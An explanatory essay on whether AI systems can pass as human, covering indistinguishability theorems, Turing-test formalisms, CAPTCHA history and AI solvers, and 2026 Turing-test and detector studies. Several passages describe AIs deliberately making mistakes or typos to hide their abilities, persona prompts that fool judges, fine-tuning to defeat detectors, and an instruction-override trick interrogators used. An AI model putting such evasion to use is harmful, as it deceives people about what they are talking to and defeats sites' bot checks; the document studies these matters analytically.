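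Developers don't need to find any of these tests. Suppose a developer trains the best possible network of one size, then the best possible network of a slightly larger size, and the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k). Then no small test has an advantage above ε against the first network. If there were such a test, adding the correction to the first network would make it only slightly larger, so the corrected network would have been a candidate for the second network and the loss would have fallen by more. The loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times, so a developer who picks the first size at random from a wide enough range has at least a 90% chance of needing only two sizes.

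Their Theorem 1 puts this together. Write p for the training distribution, q for the model and a(d, p, q) for the advantage of a test d. Choose any window length k, any ε between 0 and 1, and any limits ℓ and τ on the size and running time of the tests. With probability at least 0.9, minimising next-token loss at two model sizes gives a model q for which

|a(d, p, q)| ≤ ε for every test d within those limits.

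The model's size is at most of the order of

(k²/ε⁴) × (ℓ + k).

Both the model and the tests are recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a working memory. Their size is measured by the number of nodes. The bound doesn't depend on document length, so the model doesn't need to be larger to write longer documents.

Pinsker's inequality already implies that a model with a small enough KL divergence from its training text would defeat these tests. The new theorem does not require a small divergence. The loss can be well above the entropy of human language, provided that a slightly larger model would not lower it much further. This condition is more useful because developers can't measure the divergence but can see whether the loss has stopped falling.

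### How far the theorem reaches

The tests in the theorem are much smaller than the model. With k at 100 and ε at 0.1, the factor k²/ε⁴ is 100 million, so the bound allows a model more than 100 million times the size of the tests it defeats. A smaller model might also defeat them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't cover a judge as large as the model, and a website can use a frontier model as its judge.

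The tests also examine only k new tokens at a time, so k must be 1,000 to cover a 1,000-token essay. Even if each window satisfies the theorem, a judge with a longer transcript can combine the evidence from many windows, as with the 1,000 replies to the Friday question.

A more serious weakness is the running time, for which the theorem gives a bound of the order of

τ × (k2ᵏ)^(O(k/ε²)).

This bound grows at least exponentially in k, because the corrected network runs through every possible k-token continuation before it chooses a token, and each correction multiplies the work of the one before. With a window of only ten tokens and an ε of 0.1, the multiplier on τ would have about 4,000 digits if the constant hidden in the O were 1. A real model may be far faster than this upper bound, but the theorem does not show that a model fast enough for practical use can defeat the tests.

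Theorem 1 also assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, measured on the true distribution of text. Developers train on a finite sample and adjust the network step by step, with no guarantee of reaching the best one. Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text their method would need.

Learning to imitate a source from examples can be infeasible even when generating from it is easy. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) constructed a family of sources with this property, under an assumption about the security of digital signatures. Anyone who knows the rule behind one of the sources can generate from it quickly, and a fast algorithm can find a rule that fits any set of labelled examples. Yet no efficient learner given only the source's output can always produce a good imitation of it. The family is artificial, and human language may well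 be easier to learn, but the result means we can't assume that efficient training is possible.

A different approach is to choose the tests first. *Defensive Generation* (2026), for example, describes an efficient procedure that provably finds a model whose output a chosen class of tests can't distinguish from real data, even when the class is too large to list. The paper covers outcomes such as labels and vectors, not whole documents. Still, this kind of result is more relevant to an operator who knows roughly which tests a site runs.

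In the theorem of Cao and Vempala, the model always continues a real document from the training distribution. In a chat, it continues a conversation that it has partly written, in reply to questions that may be unlike anything in the training text. The advantage is an average, so a rare failure hardly affects it. If one cutting point in 1,000 follows a certain kind of question, catching every answer to such questions adds at most 0.001 to a test's advantage, but a judge in a live chat could ask that kind of question every time.

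Finally, the theorem compares the model with its training text, a mixture of news, code, forum posts and other material the developer collected. If a model matched this mixture perfectly, its output would look like a document drawn at random from it. Imitating a particular person, such as a woman answering messages on her phone between meetings, is a different task. The comparison also leaves out typing speed and clicks.

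### Easy to check, hard to write

Limited computing power can also work against the imitator. Cao and Vempala illustrate this with texts of the form "The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 × 97." (their numbers are much longer). A program can easily write such a line by choosing the two primes first and multiplying them. A language model that writes from left to right must produce 8,051 first and then find its factors. No known method can do this fast enough on ordinary computers when the number has many hundreds of digits. A test can quickly check that the factors are prime and that their product is the stated number.

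If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, any efficient left-to-right model has a TV of at least 0.99 from this source once the numbers are long enough. This is consistent with Theorem 1, whose model may run for exponential time and so could factor the number by brute force. It suggests that a very long running time is unavoidable for some sources.

Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, describe which sources have this problem. They consider models that write from left to right and whose only memory is the text so far. Building on earlier work by Vadhan and Zheng, they prove that an efficient model of this kind can closely imitate a source if and only if the source has a small "pseudoentropy gap". This is the difference between how unpredictable each next token can appear to a feasible predictor and how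 unpredictable the text really is. Once the long number is written, its factors are determined, but they look almost random to a feasible predictor, so the gap is large. The gap is also large for a text that gives f(x) and then x, where f is any one-way function. Better training cannot help, because the theorem covers every efficient model of this kind, however it was developed.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that the apparent unpredictability of a text equals, to within a small constant, the shortest average length to which an efficient compressor of a certain restricted type can reduce it. If human writing contains many passages like the factoring line, even the best feasible left-to-right model will have a loss somewhat above the entropy of human language.

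A model that can insert tokens anywhere can avoid this obstacle by writing the factors first and then putting their product in front of them. Private memory also helps, but only if there is enough of it. Arnon and colleagues show that a model without memory can imitate one with k bits of it by growing about 2ᵏ times larger, so a few bits make little difference. Many deployed AI systems have a hidden scratchpad or can run code, so they can choose two primes and multiply them before starting the sentence.

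A website could not use factoring to catch AIs, because people can't factor 600-digit numbers in their heads either. A question separates humans from an AI only if one can answer it and the other can't. The AI may lack information rather than computing power. In an example from Mitropolsky and colleagues, every copy of an agent knows a password and asks for it. An imitator that has never met the agent fails at once, however powerful it is. If it can talk to a copy beforehand, it asks for the password and then imitates the agent perfectly.

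### Passing for whom?

A claim that an AI passes as human is incomplete unless it names a class of judges, as every result in this section does. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) bases a general framework for testing AI on this point. It begins with the example of two people tossing a coin to decide who goes first in a game. The toss is random enough to be fair if the person calling it can only watch, but not if that person has sensors to measure the throw and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land.

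In the framework, a judge questions either a model or the real source, and the model passes with that judge if the judge's distinguishing advantage is at most a chosen ε. Both the model and the judge learn from examples of the real source. A method of building models is "pseudointelligent" with respect to a class of judges if, with high probability, the model it produces passes with the judge produced by the same kind of learning. A result depends on how many examples each side had, how complex each is, and how much computing power each used in training and in the test. Murty and colleagues argue that evaluators should put more resources into judges when developers put more into models. They also say that a judge derived directly from the model under test can't support a claim of intelligence, because the two need independent examples.

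The framework is a set of definitions. Murty and colleagues leave for future work any theorem about how many examples a judge needs to keep up with a model, so the framework can't be used to predict whether AIs or detectors will win.

An imitation that fools one judge may not fool another, so success doesn't always carry over through a chain of good imitations. A small model might pass for a large one when the large one is the judge, and the large one might pass for a person when people are the judges, but it doesn't follow that the small model would pass for a person. Mitropolsky and colleagues had to add several conditions to prove that success carries over through such a chain. No extra conditions are necessary when each imitation is close enough to survive every possible test, because the errors simply add up.

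### Have deployed models reached the limit?

Cao and Vempala prove that lowering next-token loss pushes a model towards indistinguishability, because any small test that can still detect the model can be used to lower the loss further. Neither their theorem nor any of the 2026 results shows that a deployed model has become indistinguishable.

Evidence indicates that ordinary finished texts by AI can still be told apart from human ones. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models single documents from 24 public datasets and asked who had written them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English. Pangram 4.1, a detector anyone can buy, did about as well. An advantage of 0.97 means that the total variation distance between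 the human and AI texts in this collection is at least about 0.97.

The false positive rate may be higher on new material. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though an AI may have written some of those. Progress in AI has also helped the judges. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a model's general capability and its accuracy at this task. Better training therefore produces a better detector, although it may also make the model's own text harder to detect.

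The second stage of training moves a chatbot away from typical human text, which probably explains part of the gap between the theorem and deployed chatbots. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that two commercial detectors usually judged text from base models, which have had only pretraining, to be human. The detectors did not make this mistake with versions of those models trained to follow instructions. Another feasible test might still distinguish the base models' text from human text.

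## Does it help if the judge can choose the questions?

A judge who can ask questions can do at least as well as one who can only read, and sometimes much better, because the total variation distance (TV) between humans' and AIs' answers depends on the question. "Are you free on Friday?" gave a TV of 0.1 in the dating-site example. If the site finds a question with a TV of 0.4, the ideal judge's error rate falls from 45% to 30%.

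Schnell puts this in terms of questioning strategies. A strategy π is a rule for choosing each question in light of the exchange so far. It produces one distribution of transcripts when the respondent is human and another when it is an AI, and these have a TV of their own. If humans and AIs are equally common, the least possible error rate is

(1 − the largest TV over all strategies π) / 2.

How much adapting the questions helps depends on the case. Suppose that each member of the dating site claims to live in one of 100 equally common towns, and that the site can ask each member one question, about which of two bus stops in a particular town closed last week. People know the answer only for their own town, and AIs always have to guess. If the site asks everyone about the same town, the question is useful for one member in 100, and TV is 0.005. If it asks each member about the town they named,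 TV is 0.5.

The formula assumes the AI is fixed, which favours the judge. In practice, the AI's operator can adapt it to the test. A site with a million visitors has to reuse its questions, and once operators have seen the one about bus stops, they can have the AI look up the answer. The formula also assumes that the judge finds the best strategy, but someone improvising in a five-minute chat may do much worse.

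### The Turing test as an interactive proof

Cryptographers have studied how a questioner can become almost certain of something that she can't check for herself. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains their method with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are equivalent if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. For graphs with thousands of dots, this can be very hard to determine. Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs are not equivalent. The questioner secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs are not equivalent, a prover who can tell them apart always answers correctly. If they are equivalent, the shuffled copy gives no clue about which graph she chose, so the prover has a one in two chance of being right in each round and less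 than one chance in a million of being right in 20 rounds in a row.

Bradford and Wollowski (1994), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, applied this idea directly to the Turing test. They showed that if human intelligence includes everything machine intelligence can do, and no machine with bounded resources can simulate human intelligence, then an interrogator can separate humans from machines with a probability as close to 1 as she likes. She sets problems too hard for any efficient program and sees which respondent can help to solve them. Their proof models the human as a machine with unlimited computing power. People don't have that power and are now usually worse than machines at hard computational problems, so although the proof is valid, its premise is false for any actual interrogator.

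Without the premise, the conclusion can reverse. Chutchev (2010), in a paper also called *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, points out that if some program can compute the human's answers, that program passes the test, whoever the interrogator is. Similarly, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) argue in *CAPTCHA* that, on a mechanistic view, the brain is itself a program that passes every test a human can pass, so nobody can prove that a human task is beyond all programs.

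Chutchev also proves that some tests succeed against every program whose time or memory is limited, even if the human's answers are computable. In the proof, however, the human works through a list of programs, calculates what each would say and gives a different answer. This takes more computation than the programs can do, so a person could not use this method against a program running in a data centre.

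Shieber concludes from the comparison with interactive proofs that the evidence should convince only the questioner. She is convinced because she knows that she chose her questions at random and kept them secret. An outsider reading the transcript doesn't know this, since the questioner might have written both sides herself or given the respondent the questions beforehand. Somebody who has satisfied one website's interrogator therefore can't use the chat log to satisfy another website.

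### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass any interrogation without thinking. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981), programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and therefore that sensible conversation isn't sufficient for intelligence. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this and argues that the machine's failing lies in its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner workings.

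An obvious objection is that the list would be too long. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 sentences. He replies that his machine need only be logically possible, since he is arguing against a claim about what "intelligence" means. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but people who run a website only need to detect machines that someone can build.

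Shieber calculates how long a conversation must be to rule out such a machine. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. For a chat of 1,500 characters, that is 2¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁵¹. Physicists estimate that the universe can store around 10¹²⁰ bits. Even if it could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, a list of all plausible texts would no longer fit at about 670 characters, which is less than a minute of speech. If the true capacity were another thousand orders of magnitude higher, 4,000 characters would be enough to rule out the machine.

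But a machine could store part of the list and hope that the judge stays within it. Shieber's answer is to sample. Suppose a judge draws k test conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in more than 75% of them. The probability that a machine able to handle less than half of all conversations would do so well is below

e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Half of 2¹⁵⁰⁰ is still 2¹⁴⁹⁹, so a machine that passes can't be relying on a stored list. Real judges don't sample like this. They tend to open with "hi, how are you", and a modest list of replies will cover most of what comes next. Scripted chatbots depend on such predictability, and one strange question can expose them.

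Shieber offered this as a defence of the Turing test. It shows that a respondent can't get through a long, unpredictable conversation on memorised answers. But an interrogator who can detect every lookup table may still be unable to detect a language model, because a language model doesn't need to memorise answers. It composes replies to questions nobody has asked before, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 10¹³ bits, far less than a list of answers for such a conversation would.

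### Hiding an ability and faking one

As Turing noticed with arithmetic, a respondent can hide an ability it has but can't display one it lacks. This limits which questions are worth asking. Suppose that a judge sets a task and looks only at whether the answer is right:

| Task | People right | AI right when it tries | AI's closest imitation of people | Best distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
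| Easy for both | 90% | 99% | 90% | 0 |
| Hard for people | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| Hard for AI | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, the AI can answer wrongly on purpose until its score matches people's. Only the last row, where people can do the task and the AI can't, gives the judge an advantage that the AI can't remove by trying harder.

An AI needs some skill to hide, because it has to make the mistakes a person would make. An AI asked to name the capitals of Africa should forget Burkina Faso's before Egypt's, and should forget capitals about as often as the person it claims to be. Bradford and Wollowski mention that programmers were already building "typing foibles" into programs for Turing test competitions, and that these may have helped one program to win. A judge can still catch an AI whose operator hasn't taken this trouble. Many operators don't, but they could start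 at any time.

The set of tasks that people can do and AI can't gets smaller as models improve, because people's abilities stay much the same. A site can respond by setting harder tasks, but some people will fail those too. This raises the false positive rate, first for people who are old, disabled or working in a second language.

### What a CAPTCHA is supposed to guarantee

CAPTCHAs are the main attempt to build a test on something machines can't do. Von Ahn and colleagues introduced the idea in 2000. One example they gave of the need for CAPTCHAs was a poll on the best graduate school in computer science, which the technology site Slashdot ran in November 1999. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to vote for their university, and students at MIT did the same. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

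The formal definition has three numbers. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if

- at least a share α of humans pass it with probability greater than β, and
- anyone with a program that passes it with probability greater than η could use that program to solve a hard AI problem.

A problem is "hard" if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that writing one would be difficult. This follows the practice of cryptographers, who prove that breaking certain ciphers would be as hard as factoring large numbers.

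The test's code must also be public, with only its random choices kept secret. Von Ahn and colleagues give the example of a test that shows a paragraph, either taken from a secret book or composed by a program, and asks whether it makes sense. An attacker who got hold of the book could pass without any advance in AI, so the test doesn't qualify.

They derived a "win-win" argument from this definition. Either a CAPTCHA remains unbroken and websites can tell humans from computers, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They noted that most of the AI problems that people had stated precisely and publicised, such as chess, had eventually been solved. They expected the same of problems used for security, and regarded this as a benefit.

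The argument is sound but limited, and the two wins go to different people. When reading distorted text became easy for computers, anyone who wanted to digitise books gained, but websites that used it as a test lost their defence. A website can also lose its defence without any advance in AI, because an attacker may exploit a programming error or hire people to solve the puzzles.

CAPTCHAs have another weakness compared with ciphers. If attackers learn to factor 1,024-bit numbers, a cryptographer can switch to 2,048 bits, but von Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that AI problems have no similar setting to increase. They say two things partly make up for this. First, a CAPTCHA has to resist attack only for the short time in which the visitor must answer, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years, so a site can change to a new kind of puzzle when an old one fails. Second,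 a site can repeat the test.

### Repeating the puzzle

If humans and programs differ even slightly in how often they solve a puzzle, a judge can tell them apart almost every time by setting enough puzzles and choosing a suitable pass mark. The table shows the chance of passing for solvers of different skill, if each puzzle is a fresh and independent trial.

| Success on one puzzle | At least 15 right out of 20 | All 20 right |
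|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.97% | 36% |
| 90% | 99% | 12% |
| 70% | 42% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.0001% |

If people solve 90% of the puzzles and programs solve 50%, a single puzzle gives a distinguishing advantage of 0.40. Using twenty puzzles with a pass mark of 15 raises the advantage to about 0.97. Requiring all 20 answers to be correct would exclude the programs, but it would also exclude 88% of the people.

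Repetition doesn't help if people and the program both solve 90% of the puzzles, since both then pass 99% of the time. If the program is the better solver, repetition favours it, and the site can't fix this by rejecting high scores, because the program can make mistakes on purpose. A small gap also takes many puzzles to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, as it did for samples of text. Separating people who solve 90% from a program that solves 85%, with 1% errors on each side, takes about 930 puzzles, or more than two and a half hours at ten seconds each.

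Repetition also magnifies differences between people. Someone with poor eyesight who solves 70% of the puzzles would usually pass a test of one puzzle, but would fail the test of 20 more than half the time.

The calculation is safe when the site sets the puzzles one after another. Setting them all on one page is quicker, but it lets the attacker see every puzzle before answering any. Canetti, Halevi and Steiner (2005), in *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles*, proved that this doesn't help an attacker who must get everything right. If no efficient program can solve one puzzle with probability above ε, none can solve all n with probability noticeably above εⁿ. The proof turns a program that solves whole pages into one that solves single puzzles. The new program hides the real puzzle among others that it generated itself, along with their answers. Roughly, it reruns the page-solver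 with new sets of these other puzzles until the page-solver gets all of them right, and then uses its answer to the real one.

This covers the last column of the table, where most people fail too. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets (2007), in *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, who admit to failing a fair number of CAPTCHAs themselves, gave the first proof for a page with a pass mark. Their guarantee is much weaker than the table suggests. For a program that solves half the puzzles and a pass mark of 75%, their bound on its chance of passing is

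2e^(−k/1024)

for k puzzles. At 20 puzzles the bound is above 1 and so rules out nothing, and it takes about 4,700 to bring it down to 2%. The true chance may well be close to 2% at 20 puzzles, but the theorem doesn't show it.

### How the gap closed

The first practical system of this kind, at the search engine AltaVista, asked visitors to read slightly distorted characters. It was designed to defeat only the text-recognition software then on sale, and von Ahn and colleagues report that it worked well. Yahoo used distorted words to stop programs from registering thousands of email accounts a minute. In 2003, reading such words was still an open problem in computer vision.

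von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, put the puzzles to use by giving people scanned words from old books that text-recognition software had failed to read. The answers transcribed the books with an accuracy above 99%. By then the gap was already closing elsewhere. *Video CAPTCHAs*, which proposed that users describe a short film in three words, cites a reported break rate of 60% for the distorted text on Microsoft's Hotmail. Distorted text had lasted less than ten years as a dependable barrier on one of the largest email services.

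A break rate far below 60% can still matter. A program that solves 1% of puzzles opens 1,000 accounts in 100,000 attempts, unless the site limits attempts in some other way.

Sites moved on to pictures of traffic lights and fire hydrants, and to puzzles in which the visitor drags an object into place. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, timed people on the kinds then in use and compared their results with those of published bot attacks. People were right 50% to 85% of the time, depending on the kind of puzzle, and bots 85% to 100%. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and bots took less than one. The human and bot figures come from different experiments, so the exact gaps between them are unreliable, but on these numbers no pass mark could have let most people in and kept the bots out.

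Many of those bots were built for one kind of puzzle, so a site could hope to defeat them by changing the puzzle. General-purpose models weaken that defence. *AI도 '인간 인증' 통과* (Sim, 2026), a report for the South Korean news agency Yonhap on AI passing human verification, describes a system presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The system used a model that handles both images and text, and solved 60.7% of 2,600 visual puzzles of 26 kinds. If the attempts were independent, a system with that success rate would get through within three tries 94% of the time, but would pass a test requiring 15 correct answers out of 20 only about 14% of the time. In 2025, then, repeated testing could still help to tell such a system from a human.

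Sim reports that in September 2026 the OpenAI developer Sharif Shameem announced that the company's GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. The levels include reading distorted text, drawing a circle, keeping to a rhythm and parking a car. The model used the screen, mouse and keyboard itself. As Sim points out, no commercial site uses the game as a barrier. One completed run also doesn't give a solve rate. The run is still strong evidence against the old remedy of changing the puzzle, because one general model completed levels that have little in common.

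Someone will no doubt find a new puzzle that people solve more often than the best current model. For a site to rely on it, that gap has to last longer than it takes to design the puzzle, test it on a wide range of people and install it. With distorted text, the gap lasted for years. With a new visual puzzle, the next general model could close it without being trained specifically to solve that puzzle.

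### Paid solvers

Even a CAPTCHA that no program could solve would let programs in, because a program can pass the puzzle to a person. Sim notes that attackers have long employed people to solve the puzzles their software couldn't. The site correctly classifies the answer as human, but lets in the program that submitted it.

Block describes the same trick in chess. A man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board. He plays brilliantly on both boards without knowing much about chess. A judge can't expose him by asking questions as long as he has time to relay them and the grandmasters keep answering.

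*Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* recounts how players of online games used bots to collect virtual money overnight by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Game companies responded by making monsters reappear in unpredictable places, so that the bots would miss them. Businesses then paid young people, mostly in China and South Korea, to make the moves by hand, and sold the virtual money on eBay. Some regular players of *World of Warcraft* began questioning suspicious characters in the game's chat to tell these paid workers from other human players. They treated poor English as evidence, which the paper calls "dangerously close to racism".

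People can pay solvers a small fee to get past a CAPTCHA. If solvers charge $2 for 1,000 puzzles, opening an account costs a fifth of a cent when the site demands one puzzle, or four cents when it demands 20. Four cents might ruin a spammer who makes a cent per account, but it won't deter a ticket tout who expects to make $50 on every seat. AI solvers can lower the cost further, and they don't need a workforce. The puzzles also take up honest visitors' time.

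### What a judge could still ask for

Speed is the easiest thing to demand. A fast reply is evidence of a human only while machines are slower than people, and a slow reply is never evidence, because an AI can always wait before answering. A two-second deadline will stop an agent that needs ten seconds to look at a screen and decide what to do, but it will also stop a person with a tremor, and it will fail once an agent needs only one second. Some sites instead monitor how visitors move the mouse and type. This saves visitors from solving a puzzle but has the same weakness, since an agent may learn to move like a person.

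A site can require a deposit or make the visitor's device complete a long computation. Either requirement limits how many accounts one party can open, even if machines can pass every test that humans can. But it sorts visitors by budget, and a ticket tout may have more to spend than his customers.

A person also has a body, but a judge can't observe it through text. If the site adds a camera and asks the visitor to hold up three fingers, an AI that can generate convincing video can pass that test too. An official who meets the visitor in person does get evidence of a body, but that is no longer a behavioural test.

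Questions about private knowledge, like the password that every copy of an agent knew, are more robust. A bank can ask a caller about last month's payments, but a correct answer shows only that the caller has access to the account. An agent can also answer if the customer has given it access. A website has no shared secret to ask a stranger about.

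## How well do current models pass as human in conversation?

Without a shared secret to ask about, a person can judge whether a stranger in a chat is an AI only by talking to them. Experiments from 2026 suggest that when the AI is told what kind of person to imitate, people do little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Software given the same conversations often does much better, so the conversations contain evidence that people miss.

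### Two strangers on a split screen

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran Turing's three-party game in a messaging app. The interrogator chatted with both respondents side by side for up to five minutes. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the AI's replies came after a short delay that depended on their length. The players, 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 paid participants recruited online, completed 1,023 games.

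Jones and Bergen prompted each language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the current psychology courses. In some games, they added a persona prompt, instructing the model to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. They later repeated the experiment online with 15-minute games and with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired.

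| AI respondent | Persona prompt | Length of game | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

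Interrogators who guessed at random would pick the AI as the human half the time. ELIZA's low scores show that the actual interrogators weren't guessing at random and could usually spot a weak imitation. Some of those who mistook ELIZA for a human thought it was too rude to be an AI. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

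Jones and Bergen describe a machine that wins half its games as indistinguishable from a human, but this holds only for the interrogators who played. When a machine wins 73% of its games, the interrogators have noticed a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so anyone who reversed their verdicts would be right 73% of the time. By the AUROC bound, such accuracy requires a total variation distance (TV) of about a quarter between the machine's transcripts and the humans'.

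That difference would be hard to use for detecting AIs. Jones and Bergen point out that people also vary in how human they seem to strangers, and some would probably win most of their games against other people. A website that flagged everyone who seemed unusually human would also flag these people.

### Who writes the persona?

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, although the basic prompt already described the game and how to win it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen's explanation is that the models could act human but were less good at working out what that would take.

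The Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* suggests that newer models may not need this help. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role prompt from the description of the experiment that the human players received. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. They had predicted that judges would beat chance, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs a lot from formal written Finnish. Games had no time limit and ran for 30 to 100 minutes. When judges gave a verdict after each answer, they were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times.

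However, 36 games are too few to rule out moderate skill among the judges. Their final verdicts are compatible with a true accuracy between about 35% and 68%.

A persona can also be a real person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitated one of its authors using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the imitation together, and picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the result is consistent both with guessing and with friends being right four times in five. The rules also discouraged questions such as what one friend gave another for a birthday, because they would have made the game too easy. A friend who was really suspicious would ask such questions, though a system with the whole message archive might know the answers.

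### What people go by

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the San Diego games, asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful for telling models from humans. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love, so they can easily produce convincing answers about them.

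Interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges, so the experiment doesn't establish that the tricks themselves work. Interrogators were also usually right when they judged a respondent to be human for not knowing something any AI would know.

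Judging by writing style can be less accurate than guessing. In the Finnish test, judges who relied on language were wrong 35 percentage points more often than they were right. They tended to treat colloquial words and a missing comma as signs of a person, but ChatGPT 5.2 could produce both. In *Beyond pass or fail*, typos helped reveal the humans, whose answers contained more of them than GPT-5's, but typos would be just as easy for a model to add on purpose.

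It isn't clear that people who know AI well are better judges. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of age, knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use. In *Beyond pass or fail*, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out the AI's answer from a pair, but no better when asked to pick out the human's.

People were much better at picking out GPT-5's answer from a pair than at picking out the human one. They scored 0.77 when looking for the AI and 0.27 when looking for the human on d′, a measure of skill where zero means guessing. The two tasks should be equally easy, because each pair had one human answer and one AI answer, so finding either identifies both. The evidence in the two tasks was of the same kind, so the gap must come from how people used it.

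### Longer conversations

People seem to benefit much less from longer conversations than an ideal judge would in theory. Among online participants, LLaMa with a persona won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute games, in which players exchanged nearly three times as many messages. The extra time may have helped, but the drop is small enough to be chance, and interrogators still did no better than guessing after 15 minutes.

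In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a real Reddit discussion beside one written by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B on the same topic and with the same number of comments. The 203 participants included in the analysis picked the real one 61% of the time. Accuracy was highest for threads of eight comments and fell towards chance at sixteen, although only the peak at eight was statistically significant. An ideal judge could ignore the last eight comments of a sixteen-comment thread, so a real decline would mean that readers got tired or distracted.

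### The same conversations, judged by machines

*Inverse Turing Bench* takes its 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Each judge read both conversations from a game and had to say which one was with a human. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
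| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPTZero | 89.4% | About the same | About the same |

The overall figure for people averages two very different results. People were fairly good at spotting an AI without a persona, but an AI with one misled them more than half the time. The persona prompt also removed most of the advantage of the two language models, which judged text by its meaning, much as a person would.

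The persona prompt made little difference to the accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable each token is to a language model. Telling a model to be an introverted student who uses slang changes what it says, but its words may still be predictable to a language model. GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, whereas the other two judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, were right every time. ELIZA is obviously a machine to anyone who follows the conversation, but it isn't a language model and doesn't write like one.

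GPTZero's use of token probabilities doesn't fully explain its success. DetectGPT also uses them, but scored 46% on the same pairs when run with a small, old model. An operator might defeat GPTZero by fine-tuning a model on real chats. Xu and colleagues found that commercial detectors usually classified base models' text as human, which suggests that such detectors respond to traces of the later stages of training. Fine-tuning on real chats might remove some of those traces.

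### How different are the transcripts?

A judge's accuracy on pairs can be read as an AUROC, since both measure how often the judge rates an AI transcript as more AI-like than a human one. By the AUROC bound, GPTZero's 89.4% accuracy requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.54 between human and AI conversations, while the interrogators' 54.6% requires at least 0.05. Both figures are minimums, so they don't conflict.

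Reading the scores this way is an approximation, because both conversations in a pair have the same interrogator, who often asks both respondents the same question. Comparing two answers to one question may be easier than comparing two random transcripts. GPTZero also classified the conversations one at a time, which avoids this problem, and got 77.4% right. Half were with an AI, so its distinguishing advantage was about 0.55, and the total variation distance must be at least that large.

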